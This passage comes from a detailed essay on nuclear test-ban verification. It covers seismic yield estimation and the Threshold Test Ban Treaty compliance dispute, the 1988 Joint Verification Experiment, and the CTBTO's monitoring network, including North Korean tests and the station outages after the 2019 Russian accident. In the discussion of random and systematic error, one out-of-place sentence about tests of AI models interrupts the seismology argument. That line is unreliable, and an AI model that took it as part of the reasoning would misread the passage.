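They left the choice of sensors to a new group of experts under the British seismologist Peter Marshall. Many GSE members joined it, and the treaty's list of 50 primary seismic stations came largely from the stations in the third test. The GSE also proposed 128 auxiliary stations, and the treaty has 120.

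The last changes to the lists had more to do with politics than with seismology. In late 1995 China asked for an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, and Russia refused. The Norwegian delegates offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen instead, and both sides accepted. Sound travelling through the ocean turns into seismic waves when it hits a steep coast, so an island station can detect some of what an underwater one would.

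In January 1996 Russia complained that the network would monitor its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American one in Nevada. It wanted primary stations at the nuclear powers' test sites. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed to add a primary station about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site and demote one in California to auxiliary status. In Kazakhstan they upgraded a station near the Chinese border and demoted another in the west, which kept the number of primary stations at 50. The negotiators could make such trades because they already had a list of stations and a good idea of what each contributed.

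Marshall's experts had much less information about the other three technologies in the treaty: radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles and gases from the air; infrasound stations, which detect very low-frequency sound; and hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the ocean. Ringdal and colleagues write that countries had shared little knowledge about any of them. The experts first had to establish what the instruments could achieve, and then agreed on 80 radionuclide, 60 infrasound and 11 hydroacoustic stations. They also considered a dedicated satellite system but found it far too expensive.

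The third test continued after the treaty opened for signature. In February 2000 the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over the work, using software from Arlington.

### Did the group delay a ban?

The group's history somewhat supports the suspicion that governments used its studies to avoid a decision. The group had outlined a monitoring system by 1978, but the conference did not open negotiations until sixteen years later. Throughout that time, there was always something left to improve in the instruments, the data links or the software.

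A related dispute arose within the Group of Scientific Experts in March 1986. Some delegations wanted the group's future work to reflect the state of the test-ban item on the conference's agenda, and considered the work "organically linked" with progress on a treaty. Others answered that this was outside the group's scientific and technical responsibilities. The group recorded both positions without naming the delegations. The second position protected the research from diplomatic failure, but it also allowed the research to continue indefinitely without any prospect of a treaty.

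The usual reply is that the negotiators of 1994 inherited a working design. In her foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, Patricia Lewis, a former director of the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the group with the preparatory work. The diplomats certainly moved quickly, finishing the treaty less than three years after their first session.

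It is harder to say how much of this speed was due to the group. In the same period the negotiators agreed on three other networks that no international panel had spent twenty years testing, so a tested design cannot have been a precondition for agreement. But seismologists had the hardest job, detecting and identifying underground explosions, and their field had been at the centre of the dispute since 1958. Starting from nothing would probably have delayed the negotiators more on the seismic network than it did on the other three.

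The dates suggest that governments were not waiting for the seismologists to finish their technical work before agreeing on a treaty. Gorbachev had been in power for a year when the Soviet delegation changed its position on waveforms. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, six months before the second GSE test began. Negotiations opened a year before the third GSE test reached full operation and ended more than three years before that test ended.

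The chronology does not rule out that some government used the group as an excuse in the early 1980s, but it suggests that the excuse stopped working once the major powers wanted a treaty.

The group could not have resolved India's objections to the treaty with better seismology. Indian experts attended its first session in 1976, but twenty years later India opposed the treaty because it wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament within a fixed period and disliked the conditions for entry into force. India also refused to have any monitoring stations on its territory listed, so the negotiators replaced the four Indian stations in their draft with the words "to be determined".

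### A similar group for nuclear disarmament

In December 2016 the United Nations General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set up a group of government experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. No state voted against. VERTIC then proposed a longer-lasting scientific group on the GSE model and discussed it with 33 people from eleven countries at its workshops in Vienna and Pretoria. Half came from governments, but all took part in a personal capacity, so their opinions are only a rough guide to what states would accept.

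The participants thought the mandate should come from the General Assembly, where every state has a seat whether or not it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted scientists from both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states, with lawyers and policy-makers joining only occasionally. They also wanted a mandate that would suit both governments that favour immediate abolition and those that prefer to go step by step. The group would first have to decide whether it was verifying the dismantling of warheads, the disposal of the material in them, or the accounting for that material.

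As VERTIC acknowledges, this would be a much broader task than the GSE's. Some of the materials and facilities are also highly sensitive, and secrecy may be a greater difficulty than breadth. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government agrees, and the GSE could practise every day on earthquakes, which are not secret. A warhead in a dismantling plant produces no signal that a station in another country could record. Scientists can practise on mock-ups, but at some point a nuclear-armed state would have to let foreigners near real warheads or the instruments that measure them.

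VERTIC thought that such a scientific group could begin work in the early 2020s. The government experts reported in 2019, and the General Assembly asked for a second group of government experts. Diplomats have since discussed the scientific group under the name Group of Scientific and Technical Experts, but it was not set up in the early 2020s.

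## From measurements to a judgement on compliance

The Group of Scientific Experts worked on detecting and locating seismic events, which is most of what a complete test ban requires. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to test underground up to 150 kilotons, so each also had to measure the size of the other's explosions. For most of the 1980s the American government told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The charge depended on a correction for the geology of Kazakhstan. The two governments were not due to exchange the data that could have settled it until they had ratified the treaty.

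### A limit nobody ratified

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, raised the figure overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits.

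The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested its next generation of large warheads and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A side understanding allowed each country one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because nobody can predict a yield exactly.

President Carter set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban, and President Reagan wanted stricter verification before ratifying it. Both countries said they were observing the limit anyway. The treaty's protocol required each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. The United States would not ratify because it could not measure Soviet yields well enough, and by not ratifying it went without data that might have improved its measurements. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*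 (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that many experts doubted the value of the declared yields because the protocol gave neither side a way to check them.

### From ground motion to yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and usually arrives first. Its magnitude is

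*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where *A* is the size of the largest swing in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. They average this over many stations. They then convert magnitude into yield, *Y* in kilotons, with a formula of the same form as those that divided the delegations in 1959:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

The constants *a* and *b* have to come from explosions of known yield. The American government used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept its exact values secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, worked from declassified yields. For large explosions in Nevada their relation amounts to

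*m* = 3.96 + 0.80 log₁₀ *Y*.

An explosion of magnitude 6.1 then has log₁₀ *Y* = (6.1 − 3.96) / 0.80 = 2.675, which is about 470 kilotons. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

A given magnitude corresponds to a much smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Nevada test site is in a geologically young region that is still deforming, and the upper mantle beneath it is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten. This hot rock absorbs much of the energy in a P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. Seismologists therefore subtract a correction, called the bias, from a Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula.

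American seismologists had evidence of such an effect well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The table applies different corrections to two magnitudes, using the formula above. Soviet tests reached 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect.

| Correction | Basis | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
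|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nevada formula unchanged | 470 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.20 | US government from 1977 | 270 kt | 350 kt |
| 0.35 | Lower independent estimate | 170 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 130 kt | 170 kt |

The best evidence for a large correction came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, so the hot mantle under Nevada hardly weakens them. For 33 Soviet explosions, the yields estimated from uncorrected P waves were three to four times as large as those estimated from Rayleigh waves. At Semipalatinsk, a correction of 0.45 brought the two estimates into fair agreement. P waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and arrival times that Soviet bulletins had published for decades gave the same correction. A third method, based on the frequencies in the signal, gave 0.35.

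Evernden and Marsh also compared test yields with intelligence estimates, reported in a trade newsletter, that gave several new Soviet missiles warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. The five tests most likely to have been of those warheads came out at 600 to 800 kilotons with the official correction, a range for which the Soviets had no known use, and at 400 to 500 kilotons with a correction of 0.35. The comparison is valid only if the Soviets tested the warheads at full power, which Evernden and Marsh had to assume.

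### The case for Soviet violations

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. That caution may be sensible when a government is estimating an opponent's strength, but it makes a false accusation more likely when the question is compliance.

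The accusers thought that even this correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argued that Carter's officials had adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as within the limit. Within a year, according to the foundation, Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit.

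The maximum Soviet magnitude rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 later. With a correction of 0.45, these magnitudes correspond to yields of about 55 and 170 kilotons. The Soviets may have taken advantage of a more lenient American formula, or they may have started well below the limit and worked up to it; the magnitudes fit both explanations. However, the Alaskan explosion shows that the correction was not invented in 1977.

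The Pentagon also argued that a few illegal tests at 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the later testing talks, made this argument to senators in 1987.

The Office of Technology Assessment found the seismic record consistent with compliance. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Because every estimate has some error, a country that often tests close to the limit will have some estimates above it even if it complies.

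Van der Vink directed this study and wrote the article with Paine, so the two sources are not independent. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a test ban. The testimony of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is harder to dismiss, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour a ban. One of its officials told senators in 1987 that the Soviets appeared to be observing a yield limit consistent with the treaty.

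The evidence was strong that the Soviets were not regularly testing at twice the limit, but it did less to rule out an occasional slight breach. Even with their preferred correction, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest Soviet tests since 1978 at 155 to 195 kilotons, with an average of about 175, when the limit was 150. They suspected that the rock or slight errors in the formula explained the excess, but had not demonstrated either. They also thought the Soviets would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

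The administration continued to report "likely" violations. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, to explain the word. He answered that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were in violation. He was treating a lack of evidence of compliance as evidence of a violation.

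### False alarms and missed violations

A government has to decide how far above 150 kilotons an estimate must be before it makes an accusation. Seismologists describe the scatter of their estimates with a factor of uncertainty. If the factor is 2, then 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield, which for a 150-kiloton explosion means between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Suppose a state tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the other side raises an alarm at any estimate above 200. The logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the natural logarithm of the uncertainty factor divided by 1.96. For a factor of 2, this is 0.693 / 1.96 = 0.354. The alarm level is ln(200/150) = 0.288 above the true value, or 0.81 standard deviations, so about 21% of estimates will exceed it. For a factor of 1.3, the alarm level is 2.15 standard deviations above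 the true value, and about 2% of estimates will exceed it.

The table adds the chance of missing a real violation with the alarm still at 200 kilotons.

| True yield | Kind of error | Factor 2 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | False alarm | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| 250 kt | Missed violation | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 300 kt | Missed violation | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If a law-abiding state carries out ten tests at 150 kilotons and the measurement errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 90% with an uncertainty factor of 2 and 15% with a factor of 1.3.

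The other side could raise the alarm level to 300 kilotons. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty in the yield estimates, the false-alarm rate would then drop to 2.5% per test, but the monitors would miss a 250-kiloton test 70% of the time and a 300-kiloton test half the time.

How much this matters depends on how often a cheat needs to test. A state that tested five times at 300 kilotons would have only one chance in 32 of staying below the higher alarm level every time. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned this way when they accepted a factor of 2. They expected to notice sustained cheating and thought that one undetected test would have little military value. Barker objected that the treaty could not deny the Soviets such tests "at least occasionally". A single test does have a reasonable chance of escaping detection, although the cheat cannot know beforehand whether its yield will be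 overestimated or underestimated.

Barker also described the uncertainty misleadingly. He said that a test the Americans estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would give an estimate of 150 or less only about one time in 40.

All these figures assume random errors, which vary unpredictably from one test to the next. A wrong correction for geology is a systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. Tests of AI models can have both kinds of error. If the right correction was 0.45 and the government used 0.20, its formula roughly doubled every Soviet yield. A legal 150-kiloton test would then appear on average as 308 kilotons, and more precise measurements would only have made the government more confident in a false accusation. With the alarm set at 200 kilotons,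 such a test would cause a false alarm 89% of the time if the measurements had an uncertainty factor of 2, and almost every time if the factor was 1.3.

Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining measurements of different waves. In Nevada, the random error was a factor of 1.45 with P waves alone and 1.33 with three kinds of measurement together. To remove the systematic error, they needed to calibrate their estimates with a nuclear explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

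### A private agreement with official backing

Private scientists gained access to Kazakhstan before the American government did. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. The stations were also meant to improve yield estimates under the 150-kiloton limit. The organisers were thus collecting evidence for a conclusion they already held, but they agreed to make the data public so others could check it.

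American and Soviet scientists were to staff the stations together. A press report of the time, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, says that the agreement would run for one year, after which the partners would decide whether to continue. Two Americans at a time would live at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists would go to the stations in Nevada.

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reports that researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) places the station at Karkaralinsk. The Soviet leadership formally approved the project the same day, following a memorandum from Foreign Minister Shevardnadze and five others. Its decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), instructed the foreign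 ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. The project was therefore private only on the American side.

At first the stations recorded earthquakes rather than Soviet nuclear tests, because a Soviet moratorium lasted from August 1985 to February 1987. The Soviets also agreed to set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site, and one station clearly recorded a ten-tonne blast from 255 kilometres away. Previously, the nearest stations that Western researchers could use were in Iran, Afghanistan and India, according to a grant summary on Grantome, and seismic waves had to cross geologically active regions to reach them.

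These records were more useful for detecting small tests than for settling the dispute over large ones. They could help refine the correction by showing how well the local rock transmitted seismic waves, but a ten-tonne chemical blast is a poor substitute for a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion of known yield.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in a Russian history of the project, credit it with restarting stalled talks and showing that the charges against the Soviet Union were mistaken. The first claim is plausible. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted at the time that Moscow had approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss test ban verification. The second claim goes too far, because the main evidence on yields came from stations outside the Soviet Union.

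The project may also have influenced Congress. In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviets kept to the same limit and accepted American monitoring. House members dropped the measure when the administration agreed to submit the threshold treaty to the Senate. But the House had already called for talks on a complete ban in February, before the NRDC had an agreement, so the stations probably strengthened an existing majority.

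The effect on access is clearer. The NRDC had shown that Moscow would allow seismic stations. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House refused, while Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields. IRIS, the American seismological consortium, then negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy. The programme began in April 1988 with the Geological Survey as a partner, and was to have about 20 permanent stations.

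### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

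After four trials in Nevada, the administration claimed a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. But near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changed the method's estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could do about as well once seismologists had calibrated the Soviet site.

CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, since the host had to announce the explosion and let foreigners drill beside it. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because time spent discussing CORRTEX could delay a complete ban. Gaffney opposed a ban himself, so his account is good evidence that some officials were using verification to delay, but not that everyone who doubted the seismic estimates was insincere.

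In July 1987 the Soviets proposed that each country measure one of the other's explosions with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. Teams visited the test sites in January 1988. Later that year each government carried out one explosion at its own site for the experiment.

In Nevada, measurements with CORRTEX cables put the explosion's yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, according to the Washington Post. Soviet seismologists estimated it at 140 kilotons, using data from distant stations. The American government declared that the test had been within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that American equipment had registered an American "violation".

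The American position was reasonable. An uncertainty factor of 1.3 around 155 kilotons gives a range from about 120 to 200, so the reading was compatible with a legal test. But the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests, where the administration had been less willing to accept it.

The results of the Soviet explosion were less useful to outside scientists because the American government refused to publish the yield. It also withheld the yields that Moscow had supplied for five earlier tests. The governments now had a calibrated test site, but independent seismologists still could not check the correction against it. Van der Vink and Paine maintain that the Soviets had agreed to publication, whereas a former American negotiator said in a court case that the two sides had never agreed to this.

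Some data became available in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions. For four of these, a seismic array in Norway had recorded waves that travel through the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot mantle. The yields estimated from these waves all agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but the results suggest that seismologists with a few known yields could match the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

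### The 1990 protocol

The two governments wrote both methods into a new protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provides for seismic and CORRTEX-type measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center credits the joint experiment with bringing about ratification. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

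The experiment had let both sides rehearse the procedures and allowed the American government to say it had repaired the treaty. Better relations between Moscow and Washington helped too. President Bush's first compliance report, in February 1990, had already dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests above the limit. The new wording left open the possibility that the earlier interpretation had been wrong.

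The United States could not use the new rights for their main purpose, monitoring Soviet tests, because the last one had taken place seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

Ratification did not lead straight to a complete ban either. When the Bush administration submitted the treaty, it insisted on implementing it for an unspecified period before considering further limits, and the United States continued testing until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. By then the network that had followed the NRDC agreement was operating in several former Soviet republics. It could help detect small, unannounced explosions, as verifying a complete ban would require, while CORRTEX could only measure a test that the host had already declared.

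## Monitoring nuclear tests under a treaty not yet in force

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty went unratified for sixteen years, during which neither superpower had a right to the other's data. By contrast, within two months of the first signatures, the CTBT's signatories created an organisation to build the treaty's monitoring network and run it without waiting for ratification. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but it lost data from Russian stations just after a military accident. In 2026, the organisation could not tell the United States and China from the network's data what had caused two tiny seismic events near a Chinese test site.

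### A commission in place of a treaty organisation

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission at a meeting on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. The Commission's legal basis is the signatories' decision, because the treaty cannot create an organisation until it enters into force. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by an American non-profit group, the Commission is an independent international organisation with its own budget, a host agreement with Austria and a cooperation agreement with the United Nations. It must promote ratification and have the verification regime ready by the time the treaty takes effect. Preparing the regime includes operating the sensor network and data centre provisionally.

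A state becomes a member by signing, so the United States, China and Russia are members on the same terms as states that have ratified. A state that has not signed but hosts a monitoring station can attend technical meetings as an observer, without a say in decisions.

The members pay for the Commission through assessed contributions. Its budget for 2025 was 139 million dollars, and it has had about 3.1 billion dollars since 1997 and spent around 80% of that on verification, according to the CTBTO. In late 2025 the members froze the budget for the next two years in nominal terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach 2026), a paper for a Berlin research institute, reported in August that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year.

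### The network and its data centre

The treaty lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO gives these figures for the stations on 31 December 2025:

| Type of station | What it records | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, to refine locations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
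| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |
| Total | | 293 | 321 |

The treaty's monitoring network has 307 of its 337 facilities certified, including 14 laboratories. The gas detectors are further behind, with 26 of 40 certified. They help detect underground tests because radioactive gases can leak through cracks in the rock even when particles stay trapped.

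A certified station has met the technical specifications, but it does not always send data. In 2024 the primary seismic stations delivered 88% of their data on average, the auxiliary ones 84% and the particle stations 96%. Parts of the network are also wearing out before the treaty applies. The secretariat maintained or repaired more than 130 stations in 2025 and has warned members that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life.

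The stations send their data over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre finds seismic events. Software compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold. As in the third GSE test, other software then groups the signals into events, and analysts check the list before the centre publishes it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60% of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways.

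In theory, a station with *n* seismometers can detect signals √*n* times weaker than a single instrument can, so 16 seismometers should detect signals four times weaker. The gain is smaller in practice.

The designers wanted the network to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and Floyd told Chernenko that it can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. However, the threshold varies from place to place. A country could also try to evade detection by testing in a large underground cavity, as RAND scientists proposed in the 1950s, because the explosion would then send out much weaker waves. According to Rombach, a cavity can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. At a factor of 20, an explosion of 10,000 tonnes would look like one of 500 tonnes.

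Such a test would be hard to prepare. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, a 10,000-tonne explosion would need one with a radius of about 43 metres. Gas could still escape through cracks and reveal the test, unless the cavity was in thick, impermeable salt.

### Who may do what before entry into force

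| Question | Position during the interim period |
|---|---|
| Who receives raw data? | Any signatory can. In August 2025, 153 of the 187 had access, through about 2,000 authorised users. |
| Who receives bulletins? | The same users. |
| What can outside scientists obtain? | The data needed for an approved project, free of charge, under a confidentiality contract. |
| Who speaks in public? | The Executive Secretary has described what the stations recorded. Russia objected to public statements in 2019. |
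| Who may accuse? | Any government. The secretariat supplies data and analysis, and leaves the judgement to states. |
| Who can use the treaty's procedure for clarifying a suspicious event? | Nobody. It becomes available when the treaty enters into force. |
| Who can demand an on-site inspection? | Nobody, for the same reason. |

The 34 signatories without access to the data in 2025 still had a right to it. The secretariat offers them training and equipment to set up national data centres and start using that right.

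Outside scientists have much narrower rights. According to CTBTO's *vDec* page, which sets out the terms, the contract is generally with an organisation rather than an individual, and every participant in the research must sign. The contract covers a particular area and period, and names at most three people, with their nationalities, who may request data. The researchers may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass it on.

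A seismologist who doubts a published result cannot just ask the author for the records. Her organisation has to apply for its own contract, and the CTBTO has to accept her project as viable. Independent seismologists had even less access in the 1980s, when the American government kept the Soviet yields secret. But the current terms suit long research projects better than a public dispute that may be over in a fortnight.

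### North Korea and the Kara Sea

According to Floyd, in The Korea Times, states have carried out fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades. North Korea carried out six of them. Its first test, in October 2006, was detected by 22 seismic stations, and the data centre measured a magnitude of 4.08. Its sixth, on 3 September 2017, was detected by 189 stations and had a measured magnitude of 6.07. The area where the explosion could have taken place shrank from 880 square kilometres for the first test to 109 for the sixth, partly because the network had grown and partly because the sixth test produced waves about a hundred times as large. Even the first estimate was within the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows for an inspection.

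Signatories received the station data almost immediately and the reviewed analysis on schedule. These cases were politically easy because North Korea announced each test, so nobody had to persuade a government that one had taken place.

The aftershocks were a harder technical problem because an observer could have mistaken one for a small new explosion. More than 50 followed the last test, some of them years later. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) compares compression and shear waves from the North Korean site. Explosions produce stronger compression waves, relative to shear waves, than slipping rock does. At one of the network's arrays, the ratio between the two showed with more than 99.99% probability that none of six aftershocks belonged with the explosions. The routine analysis in Vienna had found only two of the six, and an experimental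 method found the others.

Seismologists could do this because they had several known explosions at the same site for comparison. According to the paper, the result does not apply to ordinary earthquakes, even in the same area.

The network's data helped clear Russia of suspicion in the Kara Sea case. On 16 August 1997, while the network was still a prototype, stations recorded a small seismic event near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, and American officials at first suspected a secret nuclear test. *Hypothesis Tests on Rayleigh Wave Radiation Pattern Shapes* (2021) gives the event's magnitude as 3.3, places it under the sea tens of kilometres from the island, and treats it as an earthquake.

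Depth can settle whether a seismic event was a nuclear test. An event near the Chinese test site in March 2003 was five to seven kilometres down, far deeper than any nuclear test. For the Kara Sea event, estimates range from the surface to 23 kilometres, so depth alone could not rule out an explosion. The location was more helpful, because a secret test beneath the sea floor would have been very odd for a country with a test site on the nearby island. Seismologists were still publishing on the event ten years later, but they concluded without an inspection that it was an earthquake.

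### Stations that stopped sending

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's nuclear agency. Euronews (2019) reports that the Defence Ministry at first said radiation levels were normal, while the state weather agency measured up to 16 times the usual level in the nearby city of Severodvinsk.

The accident was not a nuclear test, so the treaty would not have prohibited it. But radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from any source. In the days after the explosion, the four Russian stations closest to it went offline, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues".

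According to Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, a government might have wanted them offline because the mix of isotopes in the air could have helped other states work out what kind of weapon Russia was developing. The United States would have received the data along with every other signatory.

Associated Press' *Russia resumes sharing radiation data following missile explosion* (2019) reported that Russia was sending data again from some stations by 20 August. In Associated Press' *Big questions linger as Russia shares radiation data* (2019), an American expert thought that simultaneous outages suggested the cause was not natural.

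A rough calculation partly supports him. In 2024 the average particle station failed to deliver about 4.5% of its data. If that rate also applied in 2019 and stations fail independently, the chance that four particular stations are all down at a given moment is 0.045⁴, or about one in 250,000. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation. But a fault in a shared communications link would also take out several stations together, which is roughly what Russia claimed. Either such a fault or an order to disconnect could have produced the outage pattern.

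There is less evidence about China. In December 2017 it announced that it had five certified stations. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a 2020 American compliance report alleging that China frequently blocked the flow of data from its stations to Vienna. The report gave this as one reason to doubt that China was observing its testing moratorium. The quoted passage does not identify the stations or give any dates, so readers cannot compare the gaps with activity at the test site.

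A gap in the data is only weak evidence of a test. Stations often fail for ordinary reasons, and stations outside China would still record the seismic waves from a sizeable Chinese explosion. But losing the nearest stations would make a very small explosion easier to hide, so frequent deliberate interruptions would be a legitimate concern.

### A duty or a courtesy

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will have to supply data from the stations they host. The main legal question in 2019 was whether they already had to. On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, called the transmission of data "strictly voluntary for any country". He also argued that the development of new weapons was outside the CTBTO's mandate. Russia accused the organisation of meddling by telling the public about the outage.

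The CTBTO did not dispute the legal point. One spokesperson told ABC News that Ryabkov was right about data sharing, and another told DW that the treaty was not yet binding. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* also reports that the CTBTO funds the Russian stations and Russia's Defence Ministry runs them.

Russia has mostly sent the data anyway. It hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and finished the last of its own in December 2023, a month after revoking its ratification. Floyd says that Russia still operates them and sends their data to Vienna. This is compatible with Ryabkov's view, since a state can do something voluntarily for years without accepting that it is obliged to.

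The American position is less direct. In the 2020 passage, the United States treated blocked data as a failure of transparency that cast doubt on China's moratorium. It did not call the blocking a breach of a legal duty, which would have been awkward for a government that had refused to ratify the treaty. According to Chernenko, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova made a similar complaint about American policy in general in 2026, telling reporters that Washington demands strict compliance from others with agreements it will not accept for itself.

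China has not explicitly stated whether it sees a duty to send data. In February 2026 its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, declared firm support for the treaty in an interview, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), does not mention any such duty. In practice China has recently cooperated. The CTBTO certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025 and carried out maintenance visits at two Chinese radionuclide stations.

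The first of two possible arguments for a duty to supply data rests on the general rule that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force. A nuclear test would clearly do that, but it is hard to argue that a few days without data would, especially after an accident that was not a test. The argument would be stronger against a permanent shutdown by a large country.

The other argument relies on agreements between the Commission and the host states. But only 42 of the 89 hosts had one in force at the end of 2025, and the CTBTO says these agreements cover matters such as maintenance, upgrades and exemption from taxes and customs duties. Unless a particular agreement goes further, Ryabkov seems to have had the stronger legal argument. His position would have been much harder to defend if states had provisionally applied the treaty's monitoring provisions.

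A government that stops sending data still faces political consequences, because everyone on the network can see that its stations are offline. The 2019 outage drew far more attention to the accident than a few radiation readings might have.

### The two events of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear test in June 2020. This posed a different problem for the network, because even if all the relevant stations outside China had been working perfectly, it might still have been unclear whether a test had taken place.

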